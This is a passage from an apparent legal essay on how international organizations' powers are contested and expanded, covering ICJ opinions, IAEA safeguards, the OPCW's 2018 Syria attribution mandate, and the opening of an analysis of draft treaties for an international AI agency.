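The Assembly accepted the opinion in December 1962, but the Soviet Union and France still would not pay. Under Article 19 of the Charter, a member that owes two years' contributions loses its vote in the Assembly. When Soviet arrears reached that level in 1964, the United States demanded that the Assembly apply the rule. Members feared that the Soviet Union would walk out, so they conducted almost all of the next session without formal votes to avoid deciding who could vote.

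In August 1965 the United States gave up and announced that if others could make exceptions to the duty to pay, it reserved the right to do the same. At the end of that year, 12 of the UN's 117 members were behind on their dues. The Soviet Union owed $62 million and France $17.6 million. One delegate later told a United Nations committee that, after the members' consensus of September 1965, nobody could still expect them to apply Article 19 to a state that refused to pay its share of such costs.

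The objectors had lost in court, but they then got most of what they wanted by refusing to pay. This worked because the organization needed them more than it needed the money, which would not be true of a small member.

### The presumptions of validity

In 1971 the Court added a presumption about procedure. South Africa was disputing the UN resolutions that had ended its mandate over Namibia and declared its presence there illegal. The Court said that when a properly constituted organ passes a resolution under its own rules, and its president declares it passed, the resolution must be presumed validly adopted. The Court also said that it had no power of judicial review over UN organs. It still examined South Africa's objections, because it could not answer the question before it otherwise, and rejected them.

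The 1962 presumption concerns the purpose of an act, and the 1971 presumption concerns how an organ adopted the act. Both put the burden of proof on the objector. The second presumption cannot replace the first because, as the Court held in its 1996 opinion on the WHO, following the voting rules does not give an organization a power it lacks.

In 1996 the Court gave no visible weight to the Health Assembly's own view of the WHO's powers. The presumption about purpose is probably stronger for the UN, whose purposes include peace, economic cooperation and human rights, than for an agency with one defined field. An objector to an agency's act can point to that field and argue that the act lies outside it.

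None of this establishes what a member may do while it waits for a ruling that may never come. Judge Morelli, who was in the majority in 1962, thought that only especially serious defects, such as an obvious excess of power, could make a UN act void. He reasoned that nobody could rely on a resolution if every member could treat any doubtful one as void. But members who dispute a resolution will often say that the excess of power is obvious.

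### Who can bring the question to court

Only states can be parties to an ordinary case before the International Court, so a member cannot sue an organization there. The alternative is an advisory opinion, which no state can request by itself. As *Lawmaking Through Advisory Opinions* (2011) explains, only the General Assembly and the Security Council may ask about "any legal question". Specialized agencies have a narrower right, which the Court ruled in 1996 that the WHO had exceeded.

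An organ decides by vote whether to request an advisory opinion. A state that has lost the vote on a programme must therefore win a second vote, usually among the same governments, before the Court can consider whether the programme was lawful. The majority has little reason to help. It did request an opinion in 1961, but mainly because it wanted a legal basis for making the minority pay.

Sometimes an outvoted state can take the question to another body. After its defeat in the ILO over farm workers, France went to the Council of the League of Nations. The four governments that had closed their airspace to Qatar could appeal to the International Court because the Chicago Convention gives parties to such disputes that right. The European Union goes much further by letting a member state ask the EU's own Court of Justice to annul an act on the ground that the institution had no competence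 to adopt it.

The 40 governments that voted against the WHO's request in 1993 had no comparable right. They obtained a ruling on the WHO's powers only because the act they objected to was a request to the Court, which had to check its jurisdiction before it could answer. If the World Health Assembly had instead passed a resolution declaring nuclear weapons unlawful, it would have exceeded its powers in the same way. The governments could have protested, but to get an advisory opinion they would have needed a majority in a body authorized to request one.

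### The Maritime Safety Committee

An organization may also ask the International Court of Justice about its own conduct, and the Court may find against it. The Inter-Governmental Maritime Consultative Organization, now the International Maritime Organization (IMO), held its first assembly in January 1959. Its charter provided for a Maritime Safety Committee of 14 members elected by the assembly, "of which not less than eight shall be the largest ship-owning nations". As the Court recounts, Liberia and Panama were among the eight members with the most registered tonnage, but the assembly elected neither to the committee.

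Supporters of the vote pointed out that most ships under those two flags belonged to foreigners, who often registered them there to avoid taxes and regulation at home. They argued that Liberia and Panama were therefore not "ship-owning nations" in any real sense, and that a power to elect must include a power to choose. Four days after the election, the assembly decided to ask the Court whether the committee was constituted in accordance with the charter.

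The International Court of Justice's *Constitution of the Maritime Safety Committee of the Inter-Governmental Maritime Consultative Organization* (1960) concluded, by nine votes to five, that the assembly had breached the organization's convention by leaving Liberia and Panama off the committee. The judges measured size by registered tonnage and held that the assembly's power to elect gave it no discretion to pass over a country among the eight largest ship-owning nations. In 1961 the assembly dissolved the committee and elected a new one that included both states. It also adopted the old committee's measures, which preserved two years of work on safety at sea.

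Review worked as intended in this case, but the error was easy to correct because the charter specified a number and a criterion, and the majority had to give up only two committee seats to comply. The peacekeeping opinion, by contrast, required governments to pay for military operations they opposed.

### Charters that name an interpreter

Drafters can avoid some of these problems by naming an interpreter in the charter. The charters of the ILO and the WHO name the International Court, while those of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank name the organizations' own boards.

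| Organization | Who settles a dispute about the charter | How a dispute gets there |
|---|---|---|
| ILO (Article 37) | International Court of Justice | In practice, by a vote of the Governing Body |
| WHO (Article 75) | International Court of Justice, if negotiation or the Health Assembly has not settled it | By a request from the WHO, or possibly by a case between two members |
| IMF (Article XXIX) | Executive Board, then the Board of Governors | Any member may raise a question and appeal |
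| World Bank (Article IX) | Executive Directors, then the Board of Governors | Any member may raise a question and appeal |

Under the ILO's charter, any question or dispute about the interpretation of the charter or of ILO conventions "shall be referred" to the Court, but the charter does not say who must refer it. The dispute over the right to strike reached the Court only because the Governing Body voted to send it there. CEBRI's *O direito de greve* gives the vote as 33 to 21, with two abstentions. If seven of the 33 had voted the other way, the dispute would not have been referred, even though the procedure appears compulsory.

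Article 75 of the WHO's charter may allow one member to sue another over what the charter means. The Democratic Republic of the Congo tried to use it against Rwanda in a case about armed conflict, but the Court held in 2006 that the Congo had not shown that the two countries disagreed about the charter. A government that objected to a WHO programme might do better by suing a member that had defended the programme. It still could not sue the WHO, and the judgment would bind only the two states.

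At the IMF and the World Bank, an outvoted member can start the procedure alone, which the ILO's rules do not clearly allow. The board knows the institution's business and can answer quickly. But it may have made the disputed decision itself, and its members vote according to the financial weight of the countries they represent. At the IMF, an appeal goes to a committee of governors who have one vote each, though the full Board of Governors can override the committee with 85 per cent of the voting power. The United States holds more than 15 per cent, so an override needs its support.

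The better choice between a board and a court depends on the dispute. If members disagree about an accounting term in a loan agreement, speed and expertise matter more than independence. But the board has a stake in whether the bank may refuse loans on political grounds, and a borrower with a fraction of one per cent of the votes has good reason to want outside judges to decide that question.

### Withholding money and ignoring decisions

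A member that cannot get a ruling, or dislikes the one it gets, can still resort to unilateral remedies, although their legality is often doubtful. The UN's position on withholding contributions has not changed since 1962. When the United States announced in January 2026 that it was leaving a number of UN bodies, the United Nations' *Statement attributable to the Spokesperson for the Secretary-General* (2026) repeated that every member is legally obliged to pay the contributions the General Assembly assesses.

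States can also refuse to accept the outcome. South Africa remained in Namibia until 1990, nearly two decades after the Court advised that it must leave. Russia does not recognize the mandate that a majority gave the chemical weapons organization in 2018 to identify those responsible for attacks in Syria.

Some charters let members lawfully reject an organization's rules. The World Health Assembly can adopt regulations against the international spread of disease, which bind every member that does not reject them within a fixed period. In July 2025 the United States rejected a set of amendments to these International Health Regulations, giving overreach as one reason. HHS, the US health department, said the amendments "significantly expanded" the WHO's authority over the response to health emergencies and risked interfering with the country's sovereign right to make its own health policy.

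The department also wrongly claimed that the new rules would let the WHO order lockdowns and travel restrictions. Experts consulted for *RFK Jr., HHS Wrong About WHO Power Under Updated Global Health Regulations* (2025) called this "entirely untrue". The joint statement by the health secretary and the secretary of state did not identify any provision of the WHO's charter that the amendments violated. Such a provision would have been hard to find, because the charter expressly gives the Assembly power to adopt such regulations. The statement is better read as an objection to giving the WHO more authority than as evidence that the WHO had used authority it lacked. The right to reject new rules exists for such objections, and a government can use it without proving anything.

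Members can also stop a disputed measure before an organization adopts it. In October 2025 the IMO was considering a plan to put a price on ships' greenhouse gas emissions. Lloyd's List reported that Saudi Arabia and other oil-producing states had submitted analyses arguing that the plan exceeded the legal scope of the MARPOL Convention, the main treaty on pollution from ships. These states also had economic objections, and the United States campaigned against the plan. According to Waterways Journal's *IMO Delays Net Zero Framework Vote* (2025), the responsible committee voted 57 to 49 to postpone the decision for a year. No judge considered the legal argument, but it gave delegates who disliked the plan for other reasons a respectable ground for delay.

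### Withdrawal

Leaving is the most drastic remedy, and governments have lately used it more. *United States Announces Withdrawal from 66 International Organizations* (Karsu, 2026) reports that the State Department described the bodies on its January list as redundant, mismanaged, ineffective or at odds with American interests. In September the United States also left the Group of States against Corruption, a Council of Europe monitoring body that only Russia and Belarus had left before. *US withdraws from European anti-corruption panel in latest shift* (Lee, 2026) says the administration accuses international organizations of exceeding their mandates, being inefficient and failing to adapt to American policy. That general accusation does not establish that the Group of States against Corruption exceeded its powers.

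The states that left the WHO came closer to complaining about speciality. In May 2025 the American and Argentine health ministers said in a joint statement, published by HHS, that the WHO "has shifted away from its founding mission". They also objected to its handling of the COVID-19 pandemic, its finances and its politicization. But an organization can neglect its mission without exceeding its powers, and most of the statement was about poor performance.

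The two withdrawals have different legal bases. The WHO's charter has no general withdrawal clause. Think Global Health's *Argentina, the WHO, and an Exit Door That Doesn't Exist* (2026) explains that the United States alone reserved a right to leave when it joined in 1948. To use it, the United States had to give a year's notice and pay in full for the current financial year. When the notice period expired in January 2026, it had not paid its dues for 2024 or 2025 and owed about $260 million, according to Ahram Online's *WHO assembly to decide on US withdrawal in May*.

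Argentina had no such reservation, so it relied on the Vienna Convention, which allows a state to leave a treaty that has no exit clause only in limited circumstances. The UN Secretary-General keeps the official copy of the WHO's charter and receives notices about it. ContraPunto's *Colaboración dentro del sistema de las Naciones Unidas* (2025) reproduces a WHO document in which the UN's Legal Counsel declined to decide whether he could accept Argentina's withdrawal notice and left the matter to the World Health Assembly. The WHO's Director-General advised that the notice should not take effect.

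In May 2026 the Assembly agreed on a compromise. The WHO's *Member States establish joint process to support reforms of global health architecture* reports that it took note of Argentina's communication and decided that "no further action at this stage is desirable". Health Policy Watch's *WHO Assembly Declines Argentina's Withdrawal* interprets this as a refusal to recognize the withdrawal that left the country's status unresolved, but an essay from the Petrie-Flom Center (2026) treats Argentina's exit as formalized. So even when a state leaves in protest, an organ of the organization may decide, or decline to decide, what the charter allows.

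Withdrawal is also a poor way to enforce a limit. It protects the departing state from future decisions, but the organization keeps the power it claimed and loses a member that would have voted against using it. Threatening to leave is more useful, at least for a large contributor, while a government that pays little has to rely on persuading others.

### How often the Court has denied a power

By 1998, according to Dapo Akande, the International Court had denied an organization a power it claimed in only one case, the WHO's request about nuclear weapons. That still appears to be the only case. In 2004 and 2010 the Court upheld the General Assembly's competence to ask about Israel's wall in occupied territory and Kosovo's declaration of independence, over objections that both matters belonged to the Security Council. In 2026 it accepted the ILO's request about strikes.

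The number depends on what one counts, as the main disputes since 1949 show.

| Year | Disputed power | Did the Court accept it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1949 | UN: claim compensation for harm to its agents | Yes |
| 1950 | General Assembly: admit members without the Security Council's recommendation | No |
| 1950 | UN: supervise South Africa's rule over South West Africa | Yes |
| 1950 | UN Secretary-General: complete the peace treaty commissions when one side would not appoint a member | No |
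| 1954 | General Assembly: create a staff tribunal with binding judgments | Yes |
| 1960 | Maritime organization's assembly: leave two of the largest fleets off the safety committee | No |
| 1962 | General Assembly: charge members for peacekeeping | Yes |
| 1971 | General Assembly: end South Africa's mandate | Yes |
| 1996 | WHO: ask whether using nuclear weapons is lawful | No |
| 2020 | ICAO Council: consider a defence based on matters outside aviation | Yes |

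On this broader count, the Court rejected four of ten claims. In the first three, it enforced written rules on voting, appointment procedure and committee seats. The fourth, in 1996, was the only one in which it found that a subject lay outside the whole organization's field. The Permanent Court had made a similar finding in 1922, when it held that methods of farm production were not in themselves within the ILO's field.

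Organizations have therefore usually won when the argument was about an unwritten power, but they may exceed their powers more often than they lose. Most of these cases reached the Court because a majority in some organ chose to send them. Majorities tend to ask when they expect to win, or when they need the Court's authority against a minority that will not cooperate. The World Health Assembly asked against the advice of its own lawyer and lost. A more cautious majority would have passed its resolution without asking the Court, and there would have been no case to count.

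## How nuclear and chemical weapons inspectorates extended their work

Most extensions of an international organization's work never come before a court. Two that never reached the International Court matter here because people who propose an AI agency most often model it on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) or the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The IAEA inspects nuclear material in most of the world's countries. After 1991, when inspectors discovered a weapons programme in Iraq that they had missed for years, the agency asked states one by one to accept new inspection rights. The OPCW carries out the 1993 convention that bans chemical weapons. In 2018 a majority of its members voted to have its staff identify who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria, although Russia and others insisted that the convention did not allow it.

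### The IAEA's Statute

Seventy states signed the IAEA's charter, the Statute, on 26 October 1956. Bechhoefer and Stein (1957), in *Atoms for Peace*, thought the new agency unusual because it combined a positive function, spreading the benefits of atomic energy, with a negative one, ensuring "so far as it is able" that its own assistance did not serve any military purpose. President Eisenhower, who had proposed the agency in 1953, hoped it would also draw fissionable material out of weapons stockpiles and into peaceful use.

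The Statute of the IAEA lists seven functions. The agency may support research, supply materials and equipment, promote the exchange of information, encourage the training of scientists, apply safeguards, set safety standards, and acquire facilities for its own work. Safeguards are checks that nobody diverts nuclear material or equipment to military use. The agency may apply them to whatever it supplies, but it may apply them to a state's other nuclear activities only at the request of that state or of the parties to an arrangement between states.

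Another article gives inspectors "access at all times to all places and data", and to anyone whose job involves safeguarded material, but its opening words limit these rights to agency projects and to arrangements in which the parties have requested safeguards. A state can therefore belong to the IAEA for decades without having to admit an inspector. Even the general safeguards rules that the agency wrote in the 1960s bound a state only once an agreement in force incorporated them, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026).

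The provision about requests still allowed the agency's largest expansion. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which came into force in 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise to accept IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear activities. Each then signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the agency. The Statute did not have to be amended, because a state makes the required request by signing this agreement. Hibbs (2017), in *Why Does the IAEA Do What It Does?*, reports that the annual safeguards budget grew from $1.2 million in 1970 to about $100 million in 1994.

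### What the inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq had joined the NPT and signed a comprehensive agreement. Inspectors regularly checked the nuclear fuel it had declared at the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad and found it all there. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave the agency the right to search anywhere in Iraq. Inspectors then learned that Iraq had been trying to enrich uranium by several methods and had done some of the work at Tuwaitha, in buildings they had never entered.

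The standard agreement was partly to blame. It gives the agency the right and the duty to ensure that safeguards apply to all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, including material the state has not declared. But it confines routine inspections to agreed "strategic points" where inspectors can measure the declared material, which left the agency few means of finding undeclared material.

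This looks like a good case for implied powers under the reasoning of the 1949 opinion. An ambitious lawyer could have argued that states which accepted safeguards on all their material must have accepted whatever access inspectors needed to look for it. The agency and its members used that argument for some new measures but not for the most intrusive ones.

### Which measures needed new consent

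In 1992 the Board of Governors, the agency's 35-member executive body, affirmed that existing agreements already allowed special inspections at undeclared sites. It also asked states to submit the design of a new nuclear facility as soon as they decided to build it, rather than 180 days before nuclear material arrived, as under the old rule. In 1993 the secretariat began a wider review, known as Programme 93+2 because it was supposed to take two years. In 1995 it divided its proposals into those the agency could adopt at once and those that required more legal authority.

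| Measure | Where the authority came from |
|---|---|
| Special inspections at undeclared sites | Existing agreements, as the Board affirmed in 1992 |
| Earlier design information | A Board decision, followed by a change in the detailed arrangements with each state |
| Swabbing surfaces for traces of nuclear material where inspectors already had access | Existing agreements |
| Remote monitoring and more unannounced inspections at declared facilities | Existing agreements |
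| Information on uranium mines, equipment manufacture, and fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material | New consent |
| Access to any building on a nuclear site, and to related places elsewhere | New consent |

The agency could change what inspectors did in places they were already entitled to enter, but it needed a state's consent for access to places or information the state had not promised. Swabbing a laboratory bench may reveal far more than counting fuel rods, yet it imposes almost no new duty on the host state. A visit to a factory that makes centrifuge parts but has never held uranium does impose a new duty. This division is consistent with the rule that an organization cannot create new obligations for its members by inference alone.

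North Korea soon tested the strongest of the agency's existing powers, the special inspection. In February 1993 the agency demanded one at two sites it suspected of holding undeclared nuclear waste. North Korea refused and in March announced that it would leave the NPT. The Board reported the matter to the Security Council, but the inspectors did not get in. The agency had a sound claim under the agreement but could not make North Korea comply, which may be why it has been so reluctant to demand a special inspection since. Governments that wanted better inspections had reason to prefer rights that states accept in advance and inspectors use routinely, without accusing anyone.

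### The Additional Protocol

In May 1997 the Board adopted the Model Additional Protocol, a non-binding template for agreements through which states could give the missing consent. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Additional Protocol* (2021) describes each protocol as a legal document that the agency negotiates with an individual state, giving inspectors authority beyond that state's safeguards agreement. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a state that accepts a protocol must report on its whole nuclear fuel cycle, including research and waste, and on its trade in sensitive equipment. Inspectors also gain "complementary access" to more places, often at 24 hours' notice, and at two hours' notice or less if they are already inspecting the site.

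Some states accepted quickly, such as Australia, which signed in September 1997 and was bound by December. But only eight states had protocols in force by the end of 1999, according to the dates in the IAEA's *Status List* (2024). The protocols of the states then in the European Union entered into force together in April 2004. The United States signed in 1998 and brought its protocol into force in 2009. Thailand took twelve years after signing, and Timor-Leste took almost fifteen.

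By 30 June 2025, 144 states had protocols in force and 47 states with safeguards agreements did not, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). The *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (EEAS, 2026) congratulated Guinea and Somalia on bringing theirs into force in 2026, which brings the total to at least 146.

The states without a protocol in force matter more than their number suggests. At the end of 2024, Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and Syria did not appear on the agency's list, and Algeria, Belarus, Malaysia and Tunisia had signed without completing the process. The EU was still urging Syria to accept a protocol in September 2026 (EEAS, *EU Statement on Agenda item 6(c)*, 2026). A planned nuclear agreement between the United States and Saudi Arabia does not require one. *IAEA chief says planned US-Saudi nuclear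 deal 'very satisfactory' on inspections* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the agency's Director General was content with the agreement's inspection provisions, while critics complained that it did not bar Saudi Arabia from enriching uranium.

Inspectors can easily lose access that a state has granted only provisionally, as they did in Iran. Iran signed a protocol in December 2003 but never brought it into force. It applied the protocol provisionally from January 2016 under the 2015 nuclear deal, then stopped in February 2021. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that Iran's parliament had ordered this after almost three years of American sanctions. Iran's comprehensive agreement remained in force, but the agency lost the additional access that the protocol had provided.

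The EU calls a comprehensive agreement plus a protocol the "current verification standard" under the NPT. Brazil opposes making the protocol a standard, according to Hiroshima for Peace, a Japanese disarmament project, while South Africa wants every state to accept one but agrees that it is voluntary. A draft for an NPT review conference described accepting a protocol as a sovereign decision that creates a legal obligation once the protocol is in force. Because states disagree so openly, the agency could hardly use subsequent practice to claim that states without a protocol owe the same access as states with one.

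### Changes since the Protocol

The agency met the same limit when it tried to correct one of its own standard texts. States with little or no nuclear material may sign a small quantities protocol, which suspends most inspections. In 2005 the Board decided that the original wording was too generous and approved a stricter version, but it could not change protocols already in force without each state's agreement. Twenty years later, the old wording was still in force for 13 states.

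The IAEA puts pressure on states with old protocols without claiming any new power. Its inspectors publish annual conclusions about whether states have kept nuclear material in peaceful use. For 2024 the agency drew conclusions for 175 of the 190 states where it applied safeguards, and declined to do so for the other 15 because they had the old protocols. A government that wants a favorable conclusion now has a reason to update its protocol.

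The secretariat has also changed how it chooses what to inspect. It works out the routes by which a state could obtain material for a weapon, estimates how long each would take, and concentrates on those that are short or involve sensitive material. It gives more attention to a route that would take two years or less than to one that would take five. By June 2025 the agency had used the latest version of this method for 45 states, all of which had protocols in force. Russia and some other governments had earlier worried that the agency would use such methods to enlarge its rights. The agency insists that the latest version has "no impact on the existing rights and obligations" of either side.

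That assurance is plausible for the legal rules, since inspectors may use only the measures in each state's agreements. In practice, the method can still affect a particular country considerably. The agency reports that inspections increased in a few states and stayed level or fell in nearly all the others, so the method mostly shifts inspection work among states.

### The Board's practical role

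The Statute gives the Board authority to carry out the agency's functions, subject to its responsibilities to the General Conference, where every member has a vote. An early draft would have given the Board "complete authority" to determine policy as well. Bechhoefer and Stein explain that the few states with uranium or fissionable material wrote the first drafts and expected to dominate the Board. As more governments joined the negotiations, the Conference gained powers.

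Fyhr (2024), in *Steering the Atoms for Peace and Development*, argues that the Board has nevertheless become more important than its legal texts suggest. The Conference normally meets once a year and often formally approves what the Board has prepared. The Board approves safeguards agreements and the publication of safety standards. It adopted the model protocol, and after the Chernobyl accident it helped start the negotiations that led to the conventions on nuclear safety and on radioactive waste. Since 2022 it has passed resolutions on the danger to Ukraine's nuclear plants. Its chairs often rely on precedents, although these have no clear legal status. Fyhr is a diplomat who represents Finland's nuclear interests in Vienna and is sympathetic to a flexible Board, but most of his examples are matters of record.

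These examples concern influence more than legal power. The Board needed states to negotiate and ratify a convention on nuclear safety, and to get more access for inspectors it had to write a model protocol and wait for states to sign.

The Board's practice can also weaken what the Statute requires. If the Board finds that a state has broken its safeguards obligations, it "shall report" this to all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. According to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), the Board found Iran in breach in June 2025 but deferred its report to give Iran more time. It deferred again in September and again chose not to report in November. The Statute sets no deadline, so a short delay is easy to defend, but each further postponement makes the duty to report look more optional.

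### The OPCW's decision of June 2018

The Chemical Weapons Convention both bans chemical weapons and serves as the OPCW's charter. A state that joins also accepts inspections, without a separate agreement of the kind the IAEA needs. This gives the OPCW's organs a broader legal basis for extending their work, since nearly every state has already accepted the basic obligations.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus had killed hundreds of people. After reports of further attacks, the OPCW's Director-General set up a fact-finding mission in 2014 to establish whether chemical weapons had been used, but not who had used them. In 2015 the Security Council created a joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW to identify those responsible. It blamed the Syrian government for several attacks and the armed group Islamic State for others. Russia, Syria's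 ally, vetoed the renewal of the investigation's mandate, which expired in November 2017.

In April 2018 an attack on the town of Douma killed dozens of people. Britain and other states called a special session of the OPCW's Conference of the States Parties, in which every member has a vote. On 27 June the Conference adopted a British proposal by 82 votes to 24, more than the required two-thirds of members present and voting. It instructed the OPCW's staff, the Technical Secretariat, to identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria by reporting all information potentially relevant to the weapons' origin. The instruction covered cases where the fact-finding mission had found that the use of chemical weapons was certain or likely and the joint investigation had not already reported. If a member asked, the Director-General could also help it identify those behind an attack on its own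 territory.

### The legal argument

Supporters relied mainly on Article VIII of the convention, which makes the Conference the principal organ and lets it decide any question within the convention's scope, including questions about the Secretariat's powers and functions. The Conference must review compliance and "act in order to promote" the convention's object and purpose. The Secretariat must carry out functions that the Conference delegates to it. An annex on investigations of alleged use also requires inspectors to report anything they find that might help identify the origin of the weapons.

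Russia replied that the convention gives the Secretariat technical tasks, such as verifying declarations and establishing whether chemical weapons were used, and does not mention assigning blame. In its view, the Conference had created a new function, which required an amendment to the convention. It also argued that identifying those responsible for an attack encroached on the role of the Security Council, which has primary responsibility for international peace.

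The second argument is weaker. The International Court had held in 1962 that "primary" does not mean exclusive. The Conference also claimed no power to punish Syria by force or to impose sanctions of the kind the Security Council can order. Under the convention, the Conference must bring especially grave cases to the Council with "relevant information and conclusions", so the drafters evidently expected it to reach conclusions of its own.

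Russia's argument about amendment is stronger. The convention allows amendments only if a majority of all its parties vote in favour and none votes against, so Russia alone could have blocked an amendment. The decision avoided that veto. Russia could also point out that, over the previous four years, the fact-finding mission had not assigned blame and governments had gone to the Security Council for a separate mandate to do so. This suggests that many of them doubted whether the Secretariat already had that task, although it may show only that nobody had yet instructed the staff to do it.

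The supporters still have the better case on the text. The convention forbids every party ever to use chemical weapons and expressly requires the Conference to review compliance. If someone drops chlorine on a Syrian town, the Conference cannot tell whether Syria has broken the convention without identifying who dropped it. The attribution work is therefore closer to an express power than to an implied one, and would probably pass even Hackworth's test because it is indispensable to that review.

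The argument is less direct when the attacker is a group such as Islamic State, which is not a party to the convention and cannot breach it as a member state can. But an investigator asking whether a government was responsible will often have to consider whether someone else was. The mandate to help other members on request is easier to justify, because the state where the attack occurred has to agree.

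### What happened after the vote

The Secretariat formed a small Investigation and Identification Team. In November 2018 members voted 99 to 27 for a budget that included money for it. In its first report, in April 2020, the team found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had carried out three attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. In later reports it attributed attacks on Saraqib and Douma to the air force, and in 2024 it attributed a mustard gas attack on the town of Marea to Islamic State.

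The 2018 decision had given the team a task but no new right of entry. Syria refused to deal with the team, which had to work from interviews, samples, satellite images and other material without visiting the sites. The team described itself as a fact-finder and not a court, and left others to decide whether individuals were criminally guilty.

The reports led OPCW members to act against Syria. In April 2021 the Conference voted 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's right to vote and hold office, after Syria had failed to remedy the breaches that the first report had revealed. In 2023 members recommended tighter controls on exports of certain chemicals to Syria. Russia continued to reject the team's mandate as unlawful but stayed in the organization.

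The dispute damaged the OPCW's tradition of deciding by consensus. Members failed to agree on a final document at the review conferences in November 2018 and in 2023. The vote on attribution was not the only cause, because Syria, Ukraine and the poisoning of a former Russian spy in England also divided them.

The 2018 vote had led to a record of who was responsible, but Syria opened to inspectors only after its government changed. Rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, the new authorities promised to cooperate, and OPCW teams began visiting suspected chemical weapons sites in March 2025.

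### The two routes compared

The IAEA obtained new consent from one state at a time, while the OPCW acted by a single majority decision.

| | Additional Protocol | OPCW decision |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Six years from the discoveries in Iraq to a model text, with eight states bound by the end of 1999 | Seven months from the end of the joint investigation to the vote, and a first report in April 2020 |
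| Coverage | At least 146 states, but not several that other governments worry about | The mandate did not depend on Syria's consent, but it is mainly about Syria |
| Legal security | Very hard to contest once a protocol is in force | Russia rejects the mandate, and no court has ruled on it |
| Cost in cooperation | Long negotiations, and no additional access where a state refuses | Syria shut the team out, and open divisions among members deepened |

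The OPCW's decision is presumed valid, as such decisions usually are. The convention allows the Conference to request an advisory opinion if the UN General Assembly authorizes it, but the Conference has not requested one.

Obtaining states' consent also requires political concessions. Hibbs describes how states with advanced nuclear industries and states without them agreed to link growth in the safeguards budget to growth in the technical assistance fund, which rose from about $5 million in 1970 to about $50 million in 1994. Some participants thought the bargain cynical, but it gave countries with no reactors a reason to support inspections that mostly concerned other countries.

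The comparison has limits because the organizations wanted different things. The IAEA wanted to enter more places and demand more information, and a vote of its Board could not have imposed that on a state. The OPCW wanted its staff to analyse evidence and publish a conclusion, which they could do in The Hague. The Conference would have needed a much stronger argument to let inspectors enter Syrian air bases under rules the convention did not contain. The choice between consent and a vote therefore depends largely on whether the new task imposes a new duty on anyone.

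Two cases are also a small sample, and both concern weapons, where governments have unusually strong reasons to want other states inspected and to fear inspection themselves. They are famous because a hidden bomb programme and gas attacks on civilians forced the organizations to respond. Many quieter extensions, and attempts that members stopped early, are much less well documented. The two cases are therefore good evidence that both routes can work, but not of how often either does.

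### New means or a new field?

Both organizations gained new means and stayed within their fields. The IAEA was already responsible for checking that states did not divert nuclear material, and the Protocol helped it find material that a state had hidden. The OPCW exists to prevent the use of chemical weapons, so it did not face the objection that defeated the WHO's request in 1996.

Drafters can provide for some of this growth in a charter. The IAEA's Statute names several fissionable materials in its definition and includes any others that the Board determines. The Board can therefore update the definition without an amendment, which would need a two-thirds vote of the Conference and acceptance by two-thirds of all members. The drafters of an AI agency's charter might want a similar clause for technical terms.

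The IAEA's work on nuclear security comes closer to a new field. Nuclear security means protecting material and facilities against theft and sabotage, and Hibbs writes that the agency has no statutory mandate for it. Since the 1970s the agency has nonetheless expanded from the physical protection of nuclear material into training, databases, guidance and expert reviews. Support for this work grew after the Soviet Union collapsed and smugglers began trading in nuclear material, and again after the attacks of 11 September 2001, although many developing countries resisted the expansion.

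The Statute offers some legal support for this work. It allows the agency to perform "any operation or service useful in" the peaceful application of atomic energy, and a country can hardly run a reactor safely if its fuel can easily be stolen. But the founders required the agency to guard against theft, sabotage and forcible seizure only for material in its own possession, which suggests that they left the protection of other material to each state.

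Nobody has had to settle the point, because the agency mostly offers help that a government can decline. In nuclear safety, the Statute expressly authorizes standards, and the founders' generation expected inspectors to check that installations complied with them. But states never accepted a general duty to allow such checks, and by Hibbs's account the agency gave up the idea in the 1970s. It tried to make its standards binding as early as the 1960s, but the Board never agreed. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, powerful states defeated a proposal that governments formally commit to hosting safety reviews. The IAEA has thus gone well beyond its text by offering security services, but has achieved less than its founders expected in safety, where it wanted to impose duties.

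## Applying the tests to draft treaties for an AI agency

Private authors have drafted treaties for an international AI agency. Two of these drafts are worth comparing because one describes its agency in three short paragraphs, while the other provides for organs, voting rules and inspectors. For each draft, the question is whether the agency may claim compensation for an injured inspector, inspect an undeclared data centre, lower a compute threshold, regulate what deployed chatbots may say, or declare a state's military use of AI unlawful. No court has ruled on an AI agency, so the answers are inferences from cases about other organizations.

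Compute is the amount of calculation that a developer uses to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Both treaties limit compute because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

### The drafts and their successors

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed that states ban AI systems above a "Moratorium Threshold", initially 10²⁴ FLOP, and regulate those above a "Danger Threshold" of 10²¹ FLOP. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) credits the proposal to Miotti and Akash Wasil, but the proposal's title page names only Miotti.

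In Article VI of the compute cap treaty, the parties promise only to negotiate in good faith to create an agency for "verification of the fulfillment" of their obligations. The agency's primary purpose would be to ensure effective enforcement of the treaty. It would also research how to control very powerful AI and be "responsible for adjusting" both thresholds. The Permanent Court held in 1931 that a duty to negotiate is not a duty to reach agreement, so the treaty text alone does not create an agency that could have powers. The answers below therefore assume that governments later adopt a charter that repeats Article VI and adds only the organs and staff needed to carry it out.

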